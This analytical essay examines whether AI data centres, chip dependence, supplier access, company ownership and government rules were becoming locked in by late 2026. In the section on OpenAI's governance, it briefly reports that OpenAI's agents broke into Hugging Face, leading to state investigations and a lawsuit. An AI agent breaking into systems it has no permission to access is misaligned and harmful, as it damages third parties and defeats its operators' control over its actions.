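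Rules can lose force through drift, without any change to their text, which is a serious problem for the claim that early rules bind everyone for a long time. Suppose a law puts special duties on any AI model trained with more than a certain amount of compute. If developers learn to build equally capable models with a tenth of the compute, the law will cover fewer and fewer of the dangerous ones. It will have lost much of its force, perhaps without anyone deciding that it should, yet someone who judged by the text would see lock-in. Gradual change doesn't necessarily improve rules, and drift in particular favours whoever benefits from a rule going out of date.

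Growing use of a technology can also create opponents. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises recent scenarios in which AI gradually takes over more of society for including only feedback that speeds up the process. He lists lock-in among the social mechanisms that will shape the spread of AI, but also mobilisation and counter-mobilisation, and expects that paths may branch or reverse. If each new data centre increases local opposition to the next one, part of the process has diminishing returns, in Arthur's terms. Jedlička doesn't measure how strong this resistance is likely to be, so his paper gives a reason to look for it but doesn't show that it will succeed.

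### Signs of lock-in

These theories disagree about a good deal, but between them they supply things that someone can look for. None is proof by itself.

| Sign of lock-in | Evidence against it | Drawn from |
|---|---|---|
| The leader's advantage keeps growing with each new user | The advantage levels off and rivals hold steady shares | Arthur |
| Modest subsidies or price cuts for rivals have no effect | Users move for small savings | Arthur |
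| Skills, data and equipment fit only one system, and converting them gets more expensive | Cheap conversion, or staff who work with several systems | David |
| Well-funded rivals with a better product fail to break in | A late entrant overtakes the leader, as VHS did | Liebowitz and Margolis |
| Those who gain from a rule also gain control over changing it | Opponents can amend or repeal it with an ordinary majority | Pierson |
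| Options that decision-makers once took seriously have become unavailable | The same options return to the agenda and win votes | Hogan |
| The arrangement survives after its original cause has gone | The original cause is still at work and explains it well enough | Collier and Munck |
| A rule keeps both its wording and its effect while conditions change | Layering, drift or conversion | Mahoney and Thelen |

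The table leaves out large market share because it shows little by itself. A company may have 90% of a market because its customers are locked in or because it makes the best product, and the two cases look the same until a better product appears. Similarly, a law may last fifty years because nobody can change it or because nobody wants to. Failed attempts at change are much better evidence of lock-in, especially if the people who tried had money and votes behind them.

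Liebowitz and Margolis note that a firm with an old plant will sensibly keep using it as long as running it costs less than building and running a new one. That can tie the firm to a dated technology for decades, but only until the plant wears out. The firm can then choose freely again, unless something else, such as trained staff or a supplier's contract, pushes it towards the same technology. So the best time to look for lock-in is when equipment needs replacing or a contract comes up for renewal, by checking whether the owner could realistically choose something else.

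## How far does investment in chips and data centres bind later choices?

A data centre consists of computers, a building, and power and cooling equipment. These parts wear out at very different rates, so an owner can reconsider some of them every few years and others perhaps once in a generation. Much of the writing about 2026 treats the whole investment as a single long-lived asset.

### What companies are building, and where

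According to the Financial Times, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet, which owns Google, spent about $410 billion on property and equipment in 2025 and, after their first-quarter results, planned about $725 billion for 2026. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald 2026) put the plans at $720–745 billion in July and $720–740 billion at the end of October, after Meta raised the bottom of its range and Microsoft cut its figure by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity. The planned total is nearly three times what the four companies spent in 2024. It is also well above the $600 billion that McGuire cited for American cloud providers, though the two counts may cover different companies. Not all of the spending is for AI. Amazon's cloud business accounted for only $51 billion of the $79 billion that the company spent in the third quarter.

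Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027. Bank of America's estimate for large cloud companies goes up to $1.16 trillion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*.

The largest known AI data centres are in the United States. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks them by the power available to their computing equipment. In early November, New Carlisle in Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic, came first with 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, had 946, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had 824. The city of San Diego draws about 800 on average. The order at the top is uncertain, because elsewhere Epoch AI puts Colossus 2 first with 1,246 megawatts. Epoch AI estimates in *AI data centers* that Huawei's site at Horinger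 in Inner Mongolia, China, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, though this figure doesn't measure the gap between the two countries.

Data centres can be built fairly quickly once construction starts. In late 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* reported that sites took between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) of total power, which includes cooling and is about 1.3 times the power used for computing. It also predicted that five American sites would reach a gigawatt in 2026. The November figures showed that New Carlisle, Colossus 2 and Abilene had done so, while Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio was probably still short. Abilene was some months late, since Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) put it at only 618 megawatts of computing power in late October.

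### How long the parts last

Alphabet's finance chief, quoted by Fitzgerald, said that about 65% of the company's technical investment in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment with useful lives of six years. The other 35% went on data centres, with useful lives of 7 to 40 years. *Purchase Commitments, Explained* (Sean, 2026) uses the big firms' quarterly filings to show that the company's contracts also vary a good deal in length.

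| Part | How long it lasts or binds |
|---|---|
| Servers and networking equipment | about 6 years in Alphabet's accounts |
| Supply agreements for chips and components | Alphabet's run through 2032 |
| Energy contracts | 3 to 26 years at Alphabet, the last ending in 2054 |
| Leases that have not yet begun | 1 to 26 years at Alphabet, up to 30 at Meta |
| Data-centre buildings and their fixed equipment | 7 to 40 years in Alphabet's accounts |
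| Grid connection | usually as long as somebody uses the site |

The six-year life is an accounting estimate, and a chip may run for longer or stop earning enough to cover its electricity costs sooner. Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five at the start of 2025, citing the pace of AI development. Meta lengthened its assumption to five and a half years at about the same time. Both companies report higher profits when they assume longer lives, because they spread the purchase price over more years.

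Chips also become outdated while they still work. Alphabet announced a training chip with three times the processing power of its predecessor in its *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026). According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that pace continued, a site that was the largest when it opened would, without upgrades, have less than a tenth of the capacity of the largest site two years later.

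### Sunk costs and long contracts

A company that leaves a data centre can't recover most of what it paid for it, so, like the firm with an old plant, it has reason to stay until the equipment wears out. Suppose the old site costs $1 billion a year to run, and a better one elsewhere would cost $1.4 billion a year, including payments on its construction. The company will stay until the chips wear out. Replacing them would add $600 million a year, raising the old site's cost to $1.6 billion, so the company will move.

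This mechanism therefore weakens every five or six years. It doesn't disappear, because the old building and its grid connection still work and the company would have to pay for new ones elsewhere. Scarce electricity can also speed up replacement. An owner with 800 megawatts and no prospect of more can increase the site's computing capacity only by installing more efficient chips, so it may scrap working ones early.

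Contracts can bind a company before construction begins. Alphabet's energy agreements generally contain large fees for ending them early and take-or-pay clauses, which oblige it to pay for a minimum amount of electricity even if it uses none. At the end of September, its purchase commitments were $924 billion, of which $213 billion was due within a year. Leases that had not yet begun added $130 billion. Bloomberg put the combined commitments of Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle above $3 trillion, and Alphabet's at nearly eight times their level a year earlier, according to *AI 基建掀起军备竞赛* on the Chinese technology site IT之家. The companies define these commitments differently, and some of the money will pay for video rights or consumer gadgets.

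That eightfold rise is probably the best evidence in this area that something unusual happened around 2026. But the contracts oblige companies to pay and mostly do not determine who will use the capacity. Meta, for example, has up to $14.7 billion of cloud commitments that shrink if the provider sells the capacity to somebody else. A power contract also does not stop a parliament from taxing data centres or regulating the models that run in them, although a company that owes twenty years of payments has a strong reason to lobby against such laws.

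The contracts may do more to lock in environmental harm than to limit lawmakers' later choices. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, name path dependence among the mechanisms through which AI's environmental harms grow. They want governments to require an assessment of those harms before any major expansion of infrastructure. For each site, governments can do this only until the company signs the contracts and starts to build.

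### Software written for one maker's chips

For most of the past decade, AI programmers wrote their software for chips from the American company Nvidia. They used CUDA, a set of programming tools that Nvidia introduced in 2007 and that works only with its chips. A program that runs well on these chips may run slowly or not at all on another maker's until someone rewrites and retunes parts of it. CUDA also had increasing returns, much as QWERTY did, because each new user added to the supply of trained engineers, answered questions and free code.

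The largest buyers have found it worth paying to reduce their dependence on Nvidia. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and rents them to customers alongside Nvidia's. By the third quarter of 2026 it was also selling them, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss*. Amazon filled its New Carlisle site with its own Trainium chips, and Anthropic uses both that site and Colossus 1 in Memphis, which runs on Nvidia's. Huawei's Horinger site uses the company's own Ascend chips. Much AI software is also now built on general tools such as PyTorch and JAX, which can translate the same program for several kinds of chip, at least for common tasks.

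A firm that spends $20 billion on chips can afford several hundred engineers to rewrite its software if this saves even 5% of the price, or $1 billion. A hospital or university department with thirty Nvidia chips and one programmer can't afford such a rewrite, so the cost of switching may still keep smaller users on Nvidia chips. Many of them, however, can rent a finished model and never deal with the chips.

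A customer who leaves Nvidia for Google's or Amazon's chips still depends on a supplier that designs the chip, runs the cloud service and, in Google's case, sells a competing AI model. Competition between three or four very large companies gives buyers alternatives, but it doesn't make the market open.

### Location and government

A data centre is subject to the laws of the place where it stands. The government there can inspect it, tax it, demand records from its operator or, in an emergency, order it to shut down. As long as the biggest sites stand in the United States, only American authorities have these powers over them, whatever the customer's nationality. American export controls strengthen this position by keeping the most advanced chips from Chinese companies.

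The location of data centres will probably last longer than anything else about the investment, because the easiest place to install each new generation of chips is usually a site that already has a building, cooling and a grid connection. If a company can start using new chips in Abilene, Texas, within months but would wait eight to ten years for a grid connection in Britain, it will choose Abilene in 2031 for the same reason as in 2026.

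Other countries can still build. A government with money, chips and spare electricity could have a large site in a few years, and the record for the largest site has changed hands several times since 2024. Countries without spare electricity may already be too late to get a grid connection by 2032, but they still have time to get one by 2040.

### Regions and lenders

Suppose a data centre provides a third of a rural county's tax revenue. The county hires teachers and borrows for a new road, while the local electricity company builds a power station mainly for the data centre. Ten years later, any official who wants to limit the data centre's water use has to consider the effect on the school budget. If the operator leaves, households may have to pay for the power station.

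In *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, Herrera (2026) argues that infrastructure differs from an ordinary tool because other people organise their work around it, need access to it to take part, and can't replace it without serious disruption. He worries that governments may respond only after these dependencies have formed. His paper is conceptual and contains no measurements, but researchers could apply his definition by counting the budgets and institutions that would have to change if a given site closed.

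Lenders are now involved on a large scale. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of investment-grade bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24. Other debt does not appear in the companies' own accounts. Funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl own most of Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by the Chinese financial site 金融界 in *9家科技巨头背后还有3万亿美元“隐藏账单”* (2026). The venture borrowed about $27 billion, which Meta's rent will help repay. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet has given $98.5 billion of backstops and guarantees for other companies' data centres and power equipment. Alphabet would therefore have to cover some of the bills if the tenants failed to pay.

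With this much debt outstanding, a sudden halt to AI would hurt technology companies and bondholders, which often include pension funds and insurers, so a finance minister might hesitate to order one. But investors can also slow the build-out. After the third-quarter results, the largest technology companies lost almost $900 billion of market value over their AI spending, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays the Financial Times. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all spent more cash in the quarter than they took in. They can't do that indefinitely unless someone keeps lending to them or buying their shares, and this dependence on outside money makes it easier for investors to halt the build-out.

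### How much of the equipment in 2030 will date from 2026?

The effect of one year's purchases depends partly on how much companies buy afterwards. Suppose chips last five years and yearly spending stays at its 2026 level. At the end of 2030, the chips in service are those bought in 2026, 2027, 2028, 2029 and 2030, in equal amounts, so 2026 accounts for 20% by purchase price. If spending instead grows by 25% a year, and 2026 counts as 1, the share is

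$$\frac{1}{1 + 1.25 + 1.25^2 + 1.25^3 + 1.25^4} = \frac{1}{8.21} \approx 12\%$$

If spending jumped to a trillion dollars in 2027 and stayed there, chips from 2026 would make up 15% of the total spent by the end of 2030. A crash would raise that share to a third if spending halved in 2027 and never recovered. In either case, the 2026 chips would make up a smaller share of computing power than of spending, because later chips provide more computing power per dollar.

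Sites and grid connections need a different calculation because older ones remain in use. Fitzgerald puts the four companies' capital spending over their whole history at just over $2 trillion, which leaves roughly $1.5 trillion from before 2026. The shares below assume that sites account for the same proportion of spending every year, that none closes before 2036, and that spending in 2026 is $730 billion.

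| End of year | 2026 chips, flat spending | 2026 chips, 25% growth | 2026 sites, flat spending | 2026 sites, 25% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 20% | 12% | 14% | 10% |
| 2031 | 0% | 0% | 12% | 8% |
| 2035 | 0% | 0% | 8% | 3% |

The last column is hard to believe by 2035, since 25% growth would by then mean more than $5 trillion a year.

At the end of 2030, 2026 will account for a smaller share of the sites in use than of the chips, because the chips from 2020 will have been scrapped while the buildings from 2020 will still be standing. A year later the chips from 2026 will be gone too, but the sites from that year will still be in use and may remain so into the 2050s. Chip purchases take most of the money and most of the headlines, yet those made in 2026 will influence later choices for only about five years. The sites will have an influence for decades, though if companies can keep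 building, 2026 will be just one of many years that added sites.

The four companies may not be able to keep adding sites. If they could add none after 2027, the sites of 2026 would make up about a quarter of the total until they began to close. One year's sites keep a large share only where companies can't add more later, which depends mostly on the grid. In August 2026 Texas, which has one of the world's largest AI sites, paused grid approvals. The pause is good evidence that the build-out could still be stopped, because a state that had welcomed the industry could still refuse new connections. But it also made existing connections more valuable, so a government that restricts building to keep its options open may unintentionally protect the companies that connected early.

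The table also counts purchases in the year they happen, although companies decide on some of them earlier. By the end of September 2026, Amazon had signed agreements to buy about $64 billion of property and equipment in 2027 and, on Sean's figures, about $80 billion more over the three years after that. Together with its 2026 purchases, these commitments cover about a third of its spending from 2026 to 2030 if it keeps spending $220 billion a year, as in 2026, and about a fifth if spending grows 25% a year. Alphabet's commitments equal about four and a half years of its current spending, but that figure includes energy and video rights and counts flexible contracts at their maximum. Decisions made by 2026 therefore constrain later years more than the equipment bought in 2026 does alone, perhaps much more at Alphabet, though still mostly only into the early 2030s.

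### The assets last longer than their owners

Railways and optical fibre both had building booms of this kind, and the equipment outlasted the companies that paid for it. In the mid-1840s the British Parliament approved thousands of miles of new railway, but companies built only about two-thirds of it, and railway shares crashed. Parliament merged the surviving companies into four in 1923 and nationalised them in 1948. The government sold the track to a private company in 1996, and a state-backed one took over in 2002. Trains still run on many of the Victorian routes, and the rails are still the same distance apart because an Act of 1846 made that gauge compulsory for most new lines.

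In the late 1990s telecommunications companies laid far more fibre than anyone needed. Global Crossing, which owned cables around the world, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with about $12 billion of debt, and its first investors lost nearly everything. A Singaporean company bought a controlling stake for $250 million, and an American firm took over the business in 2011. Customers went on using the cables under each owner, and later users got cheap capacity.

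AI infrastructure resembles these cases only in part. Fibre can lie unused for ten years and still be useful, but a chip left idle that long is probably scrap. If AI companies have overbuilt, a buyer in 2032 would get buildings, cooling and grid connections at a discount but would have to buy new computers. About 35% of Alphabet's technical investment is in lasting assets. Unlike a railway line between two towns, a building with a very large electricity supply might suit other work, such as ordinary cloud computing or some kinds of manufacturing.

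AI sites have begun to change users without any bankruptcy. SpaceXAI launched Colossus 1 in 2024 and still owns it, but Epoch AI now lists Anthropic, a direct competitor, as the site's user. Meta agreed to rent Hyperion for only four years from 2029, with an option to extend to twenty. It has promised to make up bondholders' losses if it leaves early, so leaving could be expensive, but the building would then be available to another tenant. At New Carlisle and Abilene, too, one company owns the site and another uses it.

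Colossus 1 will probably still be standing in 2040, but a prediction about who would use it, and for what, would have been wrong within about two years. Governments have even more freedom than tenants to change how it is used. They can impose safety tests on whoever runs a model there, or buy capacity for public research, without altering the building.

However, these transfers have mostly taken place among a few very rich companies, and data centres can change hands repeatedly while the group able to take them over stays almost the same. A change of tenant at Colossus 1 from one leading AI company to another doesn't help a start-up that can't afford the rent, or a country whose hospitals depend on both companies.

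## Are access to AI and the ownership of AI companies becoming fixed?

Most organisations that depend on AI use a model that another company trained. That company can change the terms of use, and its customers have no say in who owns it. Access and ownership can become fixed at different speeds. A ministry might change suppliers every year while the same five companies share the market, or it might be stuck with one supplier whose shares change hands every day.

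### Forms of access

Usually the developer runs the model, and customers send it requests over the internet. These customers don't need their own chips and get improvements on the day of release, but the developer can raise its prices, retire the model or stop serving a country. A customer who downloads an open-weight model can keep it permanently, because nobody can recall the copies, but must pay for hardware and staff and usually gets a somewhat weaker model.

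| Form of access | What the user needs | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|
| Model served by its developer | An account | The developer, or a government with power over it |
| Open-weight model on the user's own chips | Hardware and skilled staff | Nobody, for a copy the user already has |
| Open-weight model on rented chips | An account with one of many hosts | Each host, though the user can move to another |
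| Restricted tier | The developer's approval | The developer, or a government with power over it |

When OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable public model, in September 2026, it gave the full cyber functions only to a small group of vetted users. The public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests. By November the company had opened another model, GPT-6 Cyber, to customers in its Daybreak Red programme, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. That model had found 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. Finding flaws helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them, so it makes sense to give the repairers a head start. But a small bank that doesn't qualify for access has to rely on other people's repairs, and by the time they arrive, attackers may have an open-weight model that is nearly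 as good.

OpenAI widened access within about ten weeks, so the tiers are hardly fixed, but its power to decide who gets which tier looks more likely to last.

### Why a supplier can be hard to leave

An AI agent carries out a task in several steps, using other software along the way. To arrange a hospital appointment, for example, it needs connections to a calendar, patient records and email. If four AI suppliers each connected to fifty office programs in their own way, programmers would have to write 4 × 50 = 200 connectors. With a shared protocol (an agreed format for such connections), they would need about 4 + 50 = 54.

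Anthropic published a protocol of this kind, the Model Context Protocol, in November 2024. OpenAI and Google adopted it in 2025, and that December Anthropic handed it to a body under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after shared software. Every new connector makes the protocol more useful, so it may last as long as QWERTY has. But lock-in to a common protocol makes suppliers easier to replace, much as a standard socket lets people buy any brand of kettle.

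The protocol doesn't transfer everything a customer has built up with one supplier. An assistant that has worked with someone for two years has a record of that person's projects and preferences. European data-protection law lets people export the personal data they gave a company in machine-readable form, but generally not what the system inferred from it. Firms also adjust their instructions to one model's quirks and test the results, and they have to repeat much of this work for another model. Public bodies may also need a new tender and a new security review to change suppliers. A health ministry can make switching easier at little expense by asking for exportable records and a short term before it signs a contract. After signing, it has to negotiate for them with a supplier that benefits from refusing.

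Suppose a firm spends $200,000 a year on a model and a rival offers an equally good one for 30% less. Switching would take three engineers two months and cost $90,000. The firm would save $60,000 a year, so the switch would take eighteen months to pay for itself. If the current supplier is likely to match the price within six months, it makes sense to stay. Rapid improvement can therefore keep customers with their current suppliers, because no supplier's advantage lasts long enough to repay the cost of switching. A firm that expects this can build its software from the start to work with several models, so that switching might take a few days of testing.

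### Do customers move?

Suppliers know which customers have left but rarely publish the figures. A good measure would use records of where the same customers spent their money over several years. Without such records, the best available evidence is how fast a rival can grow.

OpenAI released ChatGPT a few months before Anthropic released Claude, and ChatGPT became much better known. Yet Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, up 1,300% on a year earlier, according to WLRN's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion* reports that 11,900 customers were each paying Anthropic at least $100,000 a year by the end of September, up from just over 1,500 nine months earlier. OpenAI's head start evidently did not stop large customers from buying from Anthropic.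 They may not have left OpenAI, because a firm can buy from both, and some of the 11,900 were probably already smaller customers of Anthropic.

Quarterly revenue growth then slowed from about 140% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, by Prothom Alo's figures. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz links the slowdown to users' dislike of several Claude models, concerns about how long customers' data was retained for one of them, and the strength of OpenAI's Astra. He also mentions claims of a seasonal dip. If he is right about the causes, customers redirected new spending within a few months of a drop in relative quality, which would be hard to explain if most of them were locked in. But revenue kept rising, and slower growth is weaker evidence against lock-in than a fall in revenue would be.

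### Seventeen changes of lead

The lead in model quality has changed often. Epoch AI counted 17 changes of lead on its capabilities index, which combines many tests into one score, from February 2024 to June 2026, or about one every seven weeks. It also estimates that the best open-weight models are only about four months behind the best models overall.

Neither figure is much evidence of how many companies are in contention. If four laboratories take turns releasing models at even intervals, each laboratory releases one every 28 weeks, and each model is better than all the previous ones, then the lead changes every seven weeks, even if no fifth laboratory ever joins them. A count of these changes shows that the leaders have not shut each other out, but one would have to count the newcomers among the leaders to learn whether they have shut out everyone else.

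Money is the main obstacle for a newcomer. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), California attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. An early lead in users helps a laboratory mainly by raising revenue and attracting investors, who pay for the next model. This is a form of increasing returns, but it benefits the company rather than a particular model, so a laboratory whose model falls behind can still have the money to return to the front with another.

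The short lag between the leading models and open-weight ones is the best evidence that the leading developers are not a closed group. If other developers can match them after four months, the necessary knowledge is not scarce, and customers who are content with slightly older models can use open-weight ones instead. A four-month delay hardly matters for translating letters, but it could matter a great deal for defending a network against attackers who use the newest model. The lag may also understate the difference, since it compares published models and the leading laboratories have stronger ones that they have not released. Open-weight models remain a useful alternative only while somebody pays to train new ones, because a downloaded copy doesn't improve by itself.

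### What the OpenAI Foundation and two states can still undo

OpenAI began as a non-profit and later added a business to raise money. In October 2025 the business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. According to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), the non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26%, worth $130 billion, and Microsoft, employees and other investors hold the rest.

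The Foundation has more power than a 26% owner would normally have. JD Supra's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments* explains that the Foundation alone can appoint and remove the company's directors. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, required this. The campaign group Not for Private Gain (2026) counts 20 such concessions and thinks the most important is that directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding on safety and security. The group's earlier *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) adds that the Foundation can halt a model's release.

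On paper, the Foundation's board could change the company's course very quickly. But according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a report by the company's critics, nine of the board's eleven members also sit on the company's board, so they would have to overrule a company they also direct. The second member without a company seat, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the states' deadline.

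A board that uses its power to protect a company's mission can still end up further from its goal, as happened at OpenAI and Ben & Jerry's. In November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. The directors took him back, and those who had worried most about safety lost their seats. The Harvard law professor Jesse Fried and his co-author Idan Reiter compare this with the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, whose independent directors could overrule its owner, Unilever, to protect a social mission (Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*). In 2021 those directors refused to renew an Israeli licence. Unilever lost billions in market value, and a year later it gave the licensee the permanent right to sell there, which the directors had tried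 to prevent.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California can take OpenAI to court if it breaks the conditions, and OpenAI must give them 21 days' notice before it restricts the Foundation's rights. Both have become more active since OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Delaware has served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, according to Baker's *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (2026). California sued on 16 November. It wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified.

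The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. California could use the same laws against a company with a different structure, so the state doesn't need to reopen the 2025 agreement to influence how OpenAI trains its models. Undoing the restructuring would be much harder, since a court would have to take shares from investors and employees or change the rights attached to them.

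The agreement could also change in OpenAI's favour. Fried told Gioino he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify it should investors dislike the structure when the company tries to list its shares. Reuters, as carried by Prothom Alo, expects a listing as early as 2027. If that is right, the states' best chance to bargain over OpenAI's ownership comes after 2026.

### Anthropic's founders and its trust

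Anthropic has already listed. It is also a public benefit corporation, and most of its directors are elected by its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document companies file before selling shares to the American public, a company owned by the seven founders holds one special share. That share carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters and on electing the remaining directors. Cloud companies and other business partners mostly hold shares without votes.

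Each founder who stays gets one vote on how to use the special share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If a simple majority of them is enough, four people can outvote every other shareholder. Their own ordinary shares, including some options, number about 1.7 billion, or roughly 9% of the company counting all the stock promised to employees and others. The arrangement separates control from ownership even more than OpenAI's does.

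The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, but the directors it elects could. It has been less clear whether anyone can dismiss the trust. Fried and Reiter wrote before the listing that a supermajority of investors could end it. They approved of this, arguing that trustees who can lose their positions are less likely to go too far. An older version of the company's founding document mentioned a threshold of 85% of the votes, according to AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. In October 2026 a LessWrong user found no way in the current version to override the trust without its consent, and presumed that the trust's own agreement, which Anthropic had not published, contained one (loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*). After reading the prospectus later that month, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

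So the founders, with their employees' support, could reverse the arrangement most easily. Public shareholders could only persuade them or sell their shares. According to the Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, once most founders have gone and their special share has lapsed, the board splits into three groups, each serving a three-year term. Companies have used this structure to slow down hostile takeovers.

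Anthropic's listing is one of the clearer cases of something settling in late 2026. Before it, the company could rewrite its rules if a limited number of private investors agreed. It now has many shareholders, who bought on the terms in the prospectus and can sue if the company breaks them. But those terms mainly preserve the founders' discretion. They set out who decides, and leave open whether Anthropic should release a given model or whom it should serve.

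### Listings and cross-investments

Anthropic sold 1.127 billion shares, including a small number from existing holders, at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion in total (Anthropic, 2026). The sale closed on 20 November and was the largest stock-market debut ever. Elon Musk's SpaceX, which also develops AI models, set the previous record in June when it raised $75 billion.

A company can leave the stock market if somebody buys out its shareholders. Anthropic is valued at about $1.5 trillion, so hardly anyone could afford to do this, and nobody could do it against the founders' wishes. Listing does help outsiders, because Anthropic now has to publish regular accounts, and its prospectus revealed details about how the company is controlled that critics had been requesting for months.

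Alongside the public sale, Anthropic planned to sell another $26 billion of shares privately to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Google also supplies and competes with Anthropic, and Microsoft also owns part of OpenAI. AI laboratories spend much of the money they raise from such partners on the partners' own chips and cloud services.

A partner can easily undo its stake by selling its shares, and Anthropic's non-voting shares generally gain votes when sold to an unconnected buyer. The purchase contracts are far bigger. Mowshowitz's figure of $800 billion is about thirty times the private sale and nearly ten years of revenue at October's rate of $81 billion a year. If a regulator made Google sell all its Anthropic shares, Anthropic might still have to buy computing from Google for years. A regulator worried about dependence would do better to look at the length of those contracts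 and the fees for leaving them.

Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face raises a different worry, that a chip maker would control the main website where developers publish and download open-weight models. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that Nvidia had confirmed it was buying the company for $12.93 billion and had promised to leave it open. Nvidia has a good reason to keep this promise, because free models give people something to run on its chips, but it also has a reason to make the site work best with its own products. New managers might also not keep the promise, and by November Jensen Huang, who had led Nvidia since its founding, had suddenly left.

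Competition authorities can try to block a purchase or ask a court to undo it later, but undoing one is slow and uncertain. In 2020 the US Federal Trade Commission sued over Facebook's 2012 purchase of Instagram, and it lost at trial in 2025. If Nvidia closed off Hugging Face, users could respond faster, because model files are easy to copy to another site. The discussions, tools and habits that have grown up around the site would be harder to move. A rival would probably appear fairly soon, though small developers would suffer in the meantime.

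### Companies or the state?

There are two accounts of who will end up controlling AI. In one, private companies keep gaining power at governments' expense. The review essay *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026) argues that AI is moving economic and increasingly political power away from governments. Research on machine learning began in publicly funded universities, but by 2022, according to one count, industry had released all but three of the dozens of significant models. Government lawyers who tried to apply existing laws found themselves outmatched. The essay likens today's technology companies to the East India Company, which once controlled half of global trade and had its own army. But the British state took over the East India Company's territories in 1858, so the comparison also suggests that governments can take power back from companies.

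The other account, Leicht's *Locked Down*, predicts a takeover of that sort. Leicht argues that no state will leave a technology with such military uses in private hands. Governments failed to contain encryption in the 1990s because software spreads easily, but advanced AI depends on large, visible data centres, nervous investors and official goodwill, so officials need few formal powers to control it at first. By Leicht's account, the Trump administration stopped Anthropic from widening access to a restricted programme, told OpenAI to delay some models, and used export controls to take Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market. After that, no sensible developer would release a leading model without asking the government first.

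An executive order then gave the National Security Agency a central role in deciding which models concern national security, and gave the government up to four weeks of access to a model before its release. Developers' cooperation is formally voluntary. Leicht expects officials to use the time to delay models they dislike, and thinks a state with the most advanced AI could use it to monitor chips and hold back rivals. If so, the government's control over AI could last.

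Examples support the early steps of this argument, but the claim that control would last is a forecast. Some of the examples also count against the argument. The administration eventually accepted Fable 5's release after Anthropic showed how its filters block dangerous requests. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a guide for investors, lists an August 2026 ruling that the Department of War had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic by labelling it a supply-chain risk. A future president could also revoke the executive order with a signature. Leicht's best reply is that once the relevant facts are classified, members of Congress and outside researchers can't easily judge whether a restriction is justified, and the agencies can say that only they know enough to decide.

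California's lawsuit against OpenAI counts somewhat against the first account. AI investment had helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus, which gave it a strong financial reason to leave the company alone.

Both accounts can be partly right. Leicht describes a mutual dependence, in which the government needs the laboratories for its strategic lead and the stock market, and the laboratories accept supervision so they can keep competing. Seven founders could keep their 50.1% of the votes at Anthropic while officials in Washington decide which models it may sell, and to whom. An American customer might care a good deal whether a company or an official refuses access, because voters can replace a government. A hospital in Zambia has no vote in either case, and if it loses access to a hosted model, it will have to rely on a second supplier, perhaps in another country, or on an open-weight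 model it has already downloaded and can afford to run.

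## Have the rules for AI settled by the end of 2026?

Many rules for AI have changed within a year or two of their adoption, though some have survived, and lawmakers keep putting a few of the same ideas into new laws. For example, President Biden signed an executive order in October 2023 that required companies to tell the government about their most powerful models. President Trump revoked it on the day he took office in January 2025, but by June 2026 he was asking the same companies to let officials assess their models before release.

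### Orders from the White House

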